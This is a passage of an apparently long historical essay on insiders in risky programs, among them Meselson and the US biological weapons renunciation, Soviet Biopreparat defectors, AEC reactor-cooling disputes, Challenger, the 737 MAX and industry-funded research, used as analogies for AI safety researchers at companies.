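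Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, prompted the review. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official papers, begins with an April 1969 memorandum in which Laird urged Kissinger to have the National Security Council examine the programs immediately. That summer Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programs. The council's formal decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing the same term and dividing the subject in the same way. Few of the advisers in the earlier cases influenced a document so clearly.

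The Pentagon was late with its part of the study, and the American ambassador to the United Nations complained that his delegation would struggle without a policy. The Soviet Union and Britain had both proposed treaties, and the British draft covered only biological weapons. The council met on November 18 and spent most of its time on chemical weapons, which suggests that by then few members wanted to argue for the biological ones.

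Nixon announced the result on November 25. The United States would give up both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, confine its research to defense, and support the British draft. Nixon would also ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using gas or germs in war. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas.

### Meselson's share

At a Harvard symposium, the future or former defense secretary Ashton Carter was generous.

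Harvard Magazine's *He Has Made the World a Safer Place* quotes him as saying that Meselson, "more than any other person in the world", was responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention. That is hard to reconcile with the record, because Britain wrote the draft that the treaty grew out of, and Laird asked for the review that led the United States to support it. Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* attributes the American exit from biological weapons to a complicated mixture of politics, secret intelligence, new technology and the Vietnam War.

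Military doubts probably did the most to determine what Nixon gave up. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want its weapons, because planners could seldom predict their effects well enough to know how many aircraft to send. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the program as finally reaching fruition just when Nixon ended it. Both accounts can be true, since Fort Detrick may have succeeded in developing weapons that the services didn't want.

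Public protest explains why the issue reached the president better than it explains what he decided. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after an aircraft sprayed nerve gas in a test. This scandal, like the use of tear gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam, concerned chemical weapons. If protest had determined the details of the decision, Nixon would have given up chemical weapons first. Instead he kept them and gave up biological weapons, which the military was much less opposed to losing.

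Nixon also went further than Meselson's September paper. In it, Meselson argued for ratifying the Geneva Protocol and pointed out that the protocol did not forbid countries to develop or produce germ weapons. He certainly wanted the program gone, but someone else in the review must have pressed for ending it outright, or Nixon saw the advantage himself.

The friendship with Kissinger may have mattered less than Meselson remembered. The day after the announcement, Meselson (1969) wrote to "Dear Henry" about a newspaper report that they were close friends and neighbors. He said he would be glad if it were true, but he didn't even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. He also apologized for the embarrassment, so he may only have been playing down the friendship for Kissinger's sake.

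I think Nixon would probably have cut the program without Meselson, though perhaps later or less completely. The case for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make too. The November decision left open whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists. Kissinger recommended Laird's position.

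On January 20, 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970), which argued that the country would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. In February, at his Florida retreat, Nixon decided to renounce all toxin weapons. Meselson later learned that Kissinger had phoned a mutual friend that evening, looking for the paper. Kissinger said that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. In that section, Meselson had borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* writer, who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

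This account of Nixon's reasons comes from Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him, and Nixon could have got the same advice from the State Department. But the paper and its covering letter survive, and Nixon overruled Kissinger's recommendation in the direction Meselson had urged. The decision looks like a reform, but a small one, since the military had no pressing use for toxins.

Meselson had access and very little to lose. He was a tenured professor who had turned down a government job, so he could brief Fulbright's committee in the spring and write for the White House in the fall without asking a superior. Irwin Welber of Sandia did not have that freedom, because he reported to the department he was warning. Meselson advised others to "go to the top", but he doubted that most people could and was not sure he could have done it himself without knowing Kissinger.

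### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders signed it but did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own capability. According to Davis, they regarded the convention as a "worthless piece of paper".

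Meselson thought germ weapons were useless to a country with nuclear ones, but the Soviet Union expanded its germ program even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* describes it as a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organization, with several thousand scientists and technicians. The army ran other laboratories under a directorate of the General Staff. The disguise worked well because a germ weapons laboratory looks much like a civilian one, even on the inside.

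Biopreparat also offered biologists work they could hardly find elsewhere. Trofim Lysenko, whose theories of inheritance Stalin supported, had held back Soviet genetics for decades. The weapons program funded modern molecular biology and offered better pay and foreign equipment. A scientist could join for the research and come to accept the program's purpose, much as curiosity had kept many people at Los Alamos.

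Many of the scientists also believed the Americans had kept a secret program. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information, and Soviet leaders stepped up their work in January 1973, around the time the information arrived. Their low opinion of the treaty suggests they might have done so anyway. But to people lower in the program, the belief made violating the treaty look like self-defense, and secrecy kept them from checking whether it was true.

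Secrecy misled people in the West too. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The CIA suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whom the American government consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible and said so for much of the 1980s. He had no salary at risk, but he cared about the treaty, and this may have affected his judgment. He kept investigating, and after the Soviet collapse he led a team to Sverdlovsk. In 1994 the team published evidence that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site.

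### Two departures

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, in Leningrad. In October 1989, while visiting France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British officials flew him to England within hours, and intelligence officers questioned him over several years. The public learned of his defection much later, and The Spectator (1993) said it was the first British publication to name him.

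Pasechnik gave Western governments their first inside account of Biopreparat. The Soviet program was an estimated ten times as large as American or British intelligence had thought, according to a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). President George H. W. Bush and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then privately pressed Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev about it.

Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in silence, Pasechnik told what he knew to governments that had suspected something for years and could demand answers. Even if the Soviet program replaced him, those governments would still have the information.

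In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts, including Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, concealed as much as they could. That December, a Soviet team that included Alibekov toured American sites in return. He later said he had expected to find a secret weapons program but saw that there was none.

Alibekov told The Independent that he resigned his army commission after the trip and went home to Kazakhstan. The new government there was also interested in biological weapons. The KGB wanted to talk to him, and someone was following him. In the fall of 1992 he left for the United States, where he became Ken Alibek.

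Alibek did badly on the test for absorption for most of his career, but fairly well at the end. For years he had accepted that his work was a reply to an American program, with no way of confirming it. When good evidence arrived, he changed his mind and resigned. Conscience was not the only reason he gave, though. The Soviet Union was collapsing that same month, and he wanted to work for his own country. He emigrated after that went wrong. The account of the tour that disillusioned him is also his own, and he gave it while making a career in the West as an expert on Soviet germ weapons.

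Pasechnik's departure still led to Alibek's. Without it, Western governments would have had much less reason to demand visits, and Alibek might never have seen Fort Detrick.

Alibek had once run one of the largest production plants, and as deputy director he knew much more than Pasechnik about how the whole system worked. Chas (2022) credits the two men with revealing that the Soviet military had developed smallpox as a weapon and mass-produced it. Specialists dispute some of Alibek's later claims, but Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, reports that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's main revelations. His confirmation mattered because a government can dismiss a single defector as a liar or a fantasist.

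### What came out and what did not

Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the illegal program in 1992 and said it had ended, as The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) recounts. He also admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September 1992, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to suspect sites. Foreign experts saw several civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down over the military laboratories, which Russia has never opened to them. Later Russian governments retracted much of what Yeltsin had conceded, and since 2021 the United States has formally accused Russia of maintaining an offensive program.

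Nobody inside Biopreparat is known to have stopped, limited or delayed its work before 1989. After that, the defections forced some sites open and made denial much harder. They probably helped shut down part of the program, but so did the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had paid for it. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, according to FAS, many for laboratories in the West.

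Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention so that they would depend less on defectors. Meselson joined the American delegation for one round of the talks. He told Statecraft that the drug industry's trade association had opposed inspections without asking the companies' chief executives. Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, told him that Merck would welcome inspections, since it already invited the public into its factories. By then the United States had pulled out of the negotiations.

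## Reactor safety researchers and the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1965 to 1976

American nuclear power plants always had inspectors, unlike the Soviet germ laboratories, but the inspectors worked for the agency that promoted the plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to build up a nuclear power industry and to keep it safe. Of the older cases, this one most resembles that of AI safety researchers who work for the company that sells the models.

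*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) uses the AEC's own files to describe how its double mandate worked. Walker was the historian of the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, but he criticizes the AEC. The regulatory staff decided which plants were safe enough to license. When it needed an experiment, it had to ask the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main job was to develop new reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran that division from late 1964, thought that high standards and reliable equipment would prevent accidents. *The Shaw Effect* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024) recounts that he considered it a waste of money to study the course of an accident that would never happen.

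### The accident study of 1965

WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC, estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Congress was then considering a law to have the government help insure power companies against such an accident. In 1964, with that law due to expire, the AEC promised Congress an updated study.

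Brookhaven's new worst-case estimates were much higher because reactors had grown. One reached 45,000 deaths, and the radioactivity could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. A consulting firm tried to show how unlikely such an accident was, but there was so little operating experience that it could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that this limit would allow two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors.

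AEC officials needed a hypothetical accident bad enough to justify the insurance law, but they didn't want to give opponents a number to quote. Clifford Beck, the senior scientist on the regulatory staff, told colleagues that they could not ignore results just because they were unpleasant. He then proposed a vague summary, with the figures to follow months later in a separate document. Industry reviewers wanted even less disclosed. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study.

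Another commissioner, John Palfrey, had argued in March for publishing the report. He told the others that they were calling the risk small enough to impose on the public but too large for the manufacturers to bear. Later that year David Pesonen, a critic of nuclear power, asked Palfrey for the report. Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Walker's account doesn't suggest that Palfrey had learned anything new about reactors in between. After losing the argument, he helped mislead the public about the report, which looks like absorption, at least in his conduct.

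The Brookhaven scientists stood by their figures, but the public did not see the figures for eight years. Walker notes in the AEC's defense that the update contained no technical discovery that engineers needed. The update had no effect on safety at the time, which is one of the five outcomes.

### Whether the water would reach the core

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is a small fraction of the reactor's normal output, but it is enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water is gone. If the largest cooling pipe broke, the hot water in the reactor would turn to steam and rush out. An emergency core cooling system would then inject fresh water. The dispute was about whether that water would reach the fuel in time. Steam might hold it back. The metal tubes around the fuel might swell and block its path,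 or become brittle and shatter, leaving a heap of fuel that water could not get through.

Until 1966 the AEC relied on the thick building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. Experts then realized that a molten core in one of the new, larger plants might break through the building, so the public's protection now depended mainly on emergency cooling. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that existing designs were good enough, but the regulatory staff and the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards wanted more tests.

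The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident in a small reactor in Idaho. They originally expected to run it in the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974. The contractor managed the work badly, the AEC changed the purpose of the test partway through, and Shaw imposed stricter quality standards on the equipment. The Vietnam War had also reduced his budget, and he gave priority to the breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used. The commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the breeder quickly. Yearly spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

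The AEC kept issuing construction permits, expecting the research to answer the open questions before the plants were ready to run. The unfinished experiments helped legitimize the plants by making them easier to approve. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it already considered the plants safe enough to license.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the break. Researchers at Oak Ridge, the AEC laboratory in Tennessee, found that fuel tubes could become brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950 degrees Fahrenheit, well below the 2,700 degrees that manufacturers considered safe.

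Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer on the regulatory side, led a task force on the results. He learned that eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs and that there was no money to reassemble the test apparatus. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the tests until two committee members heard of them on a visit to Idaho. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, who had signed the Franck Report, then wrote to the committee, and *The Washington Post* reported the story on May 26, 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's final report. The rules limited the temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident to 2,300 degrees and required designers to assume that the first rush of emergency water would be lost. A few plants would have to run at slightly lower power.

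These rules were a reform that came within months of the experiments. But Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. Some of the agency's own experts thought the rules too weak, and members of the task force distrusted the computer programs behind them. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC privately that 2,300 degrees might not always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. In 1964 Cottrell had complained that the Brookhaven study would be bad for nuclear power. He was not hostile to the industry, so his later doubts are more convincing, and they suggest that the program had not absorbed him.

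### The cooling hearings

Opponents of a new plant could take part in its licensing hearing and have their lawyers question the experts. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a report arguing that emergency cooling was likely to fail. Walker says the report contained no new information but explained the problem in terms that journalists and lawyers could use. At one hearing, according to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a lawyer brought in Daniel Ford, who had helped write the group's next critique, to assist with cross-examination.

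That December, the board considering the Indian Point plant near New York City said it did not know enough about the cooling to grant a license. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, the AEC decided to hold public hearings on the rules themselves, partly to keep the question from delaying one plant after another.

The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced a 20,000-page transcript. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities on one side, and sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as their technical arm, on the other. AEC employees sat on the board that took the evidence. Ford and Kendall were parties to the dispute, but they are right that the public had never before been able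 to examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

Under questioning, AEC staff and Oak Ridge researchers described doubts that the AEC's official position had left out. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had advised against the interim rules shortly before the AEC adopted them. Researchers who had run the small-scale tests traveled from Idaho to Washington for the hearings. Wellock reports that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. That May, *Science* published an article titled "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter is Hard", which Idaho National Laboratory cites in its own history.

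*Science* also published allegations that Shaw's division had forbidden safety researchers to deal directly with the regulatory staff. If that is true, the citizens' groups could ask the AEC's researchers questions that its own regulators could not.

In December 1973 the AEC replaced the interim rules with stricter ones. It lowered the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees and specified in more detail how manufacturers had to calculate what would happen in an accident. Dixy Lee Ray, who had become chairman that year, also took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw and pushed for a large increase in its budget. Both changes were reforms, and the AEC would probably not have tightened rules it had called adequate two years earlier if its own experts had not disputed them in public.

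### Alvin Weinberg loses Oak Ridge

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had proposed the type of reactor that powered the first nuclear submarine and that utilities later adopted on land. He was enthusiastic about nuclear energy all his life, but came to think that the AEC took its dangers too lightly. Weinberg recalled being speechless when Chet Holifield, a congressman on the Joint Committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy" (Energy From Thorium, *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography*, 2022).

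Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory for the AEC, told Weinberg in 1972 that it was firing him. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008).

The memoir partly supports the view, often repeated, that Weinberg lost his job for raising safety concerns, but he also gave other reasons. He was promoting a molten-salt breeder that he thought was safer than Shaw's, so his technical rivalry with Shaw is hard to separate from his worries about safety. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he added that he had worked with two senators to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory, and that Holifield "blew his stack". Weinberg agreed that Shaw and Holifield had wanted him fired but thought he had left at an appropriate time.

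Researchers at his laboratory had already testified, and his removal did not silence them. Less prominent people were not as well protected. Idaho National Laboratory describes a belief among staff at the test site that managers were getting rid of dissenters, although some of them would have lost their jobs to the budget cuts anyway.

### Congress splits the agency

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and split its double mandate, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to a separate agency. But a separate regulator can still depend on the industry's own people, as the Federal Aviation Administration later did with inspectors paid by Boeing.

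The cooling dispute was only one reason for the split. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was making "a mockery" of the new environmental law, and the agency was losing public trust over radiation limits and the hot water that plants released into rivers. President Nixon wanted to reorganize energy policy in any case. Still, the hearings made the AEC look more like a promoter than a regulator, and Wellock writes that even members of the Joint Committee, long the AEC's protector, became interested in breaking it up. The researchers and their allies contributed to the law that split the agency, but nobody can say it would have failed without them.

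### Four engineers resign

In early 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, quit together and called in reporters. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that they planned to work full time for a California ballot measure to restrict new reactors. They had spent most of their careers building and promoting nuclear plants. Minor wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons were now "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

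Robert Pollard, who managed the safety review of Indian Point for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resigned at about the same time. He called the plants there unsafe, and CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) quotes him as saying he could not "in conscience remain silent". Congress had created the commission to put safety first, so his departure is some evidence that the split had not changed everything.

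All four explained their resignations to Congress within weeks, whereas Rotblat had been ordered to tell nobody why he left Los Alamos. Nader writes in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that John Pastore, the Joint Committee's chairman and a longtime supporter of nuclear power, invited the four to testify on February 18. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed their concerns and concluded that it was already giving each one adequate consideration. California voters rejected the ballot measure that June by about two to one. The resignations had little direct effect on reactors, but they gave the critics four people who knew the plants from the inside. The Union of Concerned Scientists later asked the commission to let Pollard take part in one of its meetings.

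### Inside knowledge and an outside forum

The fate of the Brookhaven update is good evidence that safety researchers were more effective when outsiders could force the AEC to release their work. In October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study. He did not have the figures, which the scientists had no way to publish, and the AEC repeated its denial. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the same document, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release it.

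The cooling dispute followed a similar course. The researchers in Idaho ran tests that the Union of Concerned Scientists could not have run, but they could not make Shaw or the commissioners answer questions in public. Once lawyers could question the researchers under the AEC's own procedures, managers no longer controlled which doubts entered the record.

The lawyers did more by asking questions than by winning cases. Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth went to court over twenty plants licensed under the interim rules, but in 1975 an appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close them or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975). In another case, the challengers had sworn statements from an AEC staff member about a newly discovered problem with reactor fuel (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The judges saw their job as making sure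 the agency's process was sound, and they found it adequate.

Of the researchers, the lawyers and Congress, only Congress could abolish the AEC, but it was late to restrain the agency. The Joint Committee had pressed the AEC for years to license plants faster, and it found out about the failed tests by accident. The researchers and the lawyers together deserve most of the credit for the cooling rules.

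### Whether the margins were adequate

Reactor manufacturers argued throughout that their designs were safe and that the AEC was studying unrealistic accidents. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, said that researchers could not simulate the instant, complete break of a large pipe because "things don't break that way". The industry could also point out that the Idaho apparatus was a poor model of a power plant because it had only one cooling loop. Real plants had two to four, which gave the water more ways to reach the core.

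Later evidence mostly favored the manufacturers on this point. Walker writes that the cooling problems eventually proved solvable. In loss-of-coolant tests with nuclear fuel, which began at LOFT in December 1978, the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed well below the temperature limit. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1973 rules had been very cautious and let companies use more realistic calculations. But the researchers were right that the AEC was licensing plants without knowing how large the safety margin was. In 1971 nobody could show how large it was, not even the companies that were sure of it.

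In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the odds of a serious accident. Its leaders hoped that his study would finally supersede WASH-740, and Ramey joked that he would be against it if it showed the loss of even one life. Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 found that the consequences would usually be small, but it put the chance of an accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that experts had assumed. It traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and failures that disabled several systems at once, whereas both sides had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe.

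At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

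## Studies of how organizations change the people inside them

Most of the insiders described above left a record because they resigned, testified or wrote memoirs. Social scientists have studied ordinary employees, sometimes with data on what thousands of them did. Few of these employees thought their program was dangerous. But the studies cover pressures that a worried insider would also face, from colleagues, schedules, sponsors and future employers, and they give some idea of what people risk by objecting.

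### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. Then, at a high school, he debated a scientist from the Livermore weapons laboratory and was struck by how honorable the man thought his work was. MIT News reports that Gusterson moved to Livermore three years later, in 1987, to study the people who worked at the laboratory. He stayed two and a half years, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Nuclear Rites*. He told Guernica that he went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group, basketball team and baseball team.

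Many of the scientists were Christians, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to the University of California Press's summary of the book. Many settled their doubts by arguing that the bombs deterred war so well that nobody would ever use them. This allowed a physicist to see a hydrogen bomb as more acceptable than napalm, which armies did use.

Daily life at the laboratory reinforced the argument. In a review of *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) points out that Gusterson treated the security clearance as a rite of passage. Employees could not discuss their work at home, and one wife learned what her husband did only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. Some employees stayed away from peace activists' meetings because going might look suspicious. Nuclear tests mattered even more. Each successful test showed a team that it could control a bomb, and Gusterson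 thought this made the whole system of deterrence seem controllable too. Most of the scientists mentioned only in passing what the weapons would do to people.

Gusterson concluded that the laboratory changed its recruits' feelings as well as their beliefs. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements".

Gusterson's work comes closest to a direct study of absorption in a weapons program, but it can't show how common absorption was. He mostly met people who had already joined and stayed, so he could not compare their views before and after joining. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought most employees had come for the pay and had never thought much about the ethics. If he was right, most employees had few doubts for the laboratory to overcome.

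### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and the official investigators' interviews, and interviewed some of the participants herself. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, and that the danger had grown out of how people applied them. She had initially suspected that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

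Vaughan called what happened with the O-rings the normalization of deviance. People in an organization become so used to departing from their own standards that they no longer notice they are doing it.

1. The design was supposed to keep hot gas from damaging the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.
2. They studied the damage and calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint.
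3. Managers reviewed the analysis and formally accepted the risk.
4. Later shuttles came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. Engineers then compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design.

By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them four years earlier. They had a reason each time they accepted more, and a new employee would have learned the latest standard as normal.

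Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did object the evening before the launch. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was thin by the agency's usual standards because some rings had been damaged in warm weather too. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. Normalization was therefore incomplete, and the disaster also depended on who had the authority to decide.

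Vaughan chose this case because it ended in disaster. Engineers elsewhere accept small anomalies all the time without harm, and her method cannot show how often the habit is dangerous. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. The investigators, whom Vaughan assisted, found that the agency had come to tolerate foam strikes in much the same way. Their finding supports hers, though it concerns the same agency.

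Her account also shows a weakness in the test for absorption used so far, which is whether people who moved away from a written condition can name new evidence. The engineers had a written standard, and they could always cite another safe flight as new evidence. But a safe flight proved very little. If the shuttle had a 2 percent chance of disaster on each flight, it would still have had about a 62 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last one (0.98^24 ≈ 0.62). New evidence should count only if it would probably have been different had the original worry been right.

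### Pressure on the people who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on some Boeing employees to help certify Boeing's aircraft. Boeing pays these authorized representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

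Boeing surveyed the unit that included the representatives in November 2016, at the height of the certification work, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. More than 520 people took part, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

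At a hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized that 97 percent of survey respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But 29 percent in the same survey worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the investigation.

The survey is good evidence that many representatives felt pressure, but it does not show how many gave in to it. It has no comparison group, such as FAA employees doing similar work. The other evidence about the representatives' conduct comes from individual cases. Business Jet Traveler describes one in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture at the FAA. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation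 in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit (Claims Journal, 2020).

The House report also describes the case of Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the plane. In the summer of 2018 he warned his superiors that exhausted workers were making the production line unsafe and recommended that they stop it for a while. They didn't, and he retired that August. After the first crash, he wrote to Muilenburg, then to Boeing's lawyers, and on February 19, 2019 to every member of the board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board never answered. The second crash came less than three weeks later. Boeing didn't slow production until April, when it went from 52 planes a month to 42.

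The investigators found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson identified had contributed to either crash. His case is still a fairly clear example of an insider who objected and then left, with little effect. He had the rank and detailed knowledge that should make an objector hard to ignore, yet even the FAA took five months to interview him, and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it to.

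### Who pays for a drug trial

Medical researchers have much more data on what happens when a company pays to have its own product tested. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers usually disclose who funded a clinical trial, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 27 percent more likely to find that a treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The design flaws that standard checks look for did not explain the difference.

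The pattern also appears among prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. They also favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with at least one industry author and 79 percent of trials with none.

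*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. Of the 40 industry-sponsored trials, 32 were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored trials were therefore more often positive, which is the usual pattern, but 11 trials are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

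A company can make its published results more favorable without dishonest scientists. It can test its most promising drug, compare it with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The Cochrane figures measure the combined effect of all such choices, so we can't tell from them how much came from researchers whose own judgment had come to favor the sponsor.

### Regulators with an eye on the next job

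Officials who hope to work in an industry might go easy on it, or they might be tough on it to show a future employer their skill. Researchers have found evidence of both.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office favored their future employers, granting 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million applications decided between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners who handled them and to those examiners' later employers.

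Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, and the same firm's results with different examiners. This largely rules out the possibility that some examiners are lenient with everybody or that some firms file better applications. The office also assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners could not pick out the easy ones. Three other findings support the same conclusion.

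- Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped for a job.
- The favoritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Other inventors later cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that they were weaker.

None of this requires an explicit bargain, since an examiner who simply wanted to stay on good terms with a firm would produce the same numbers.

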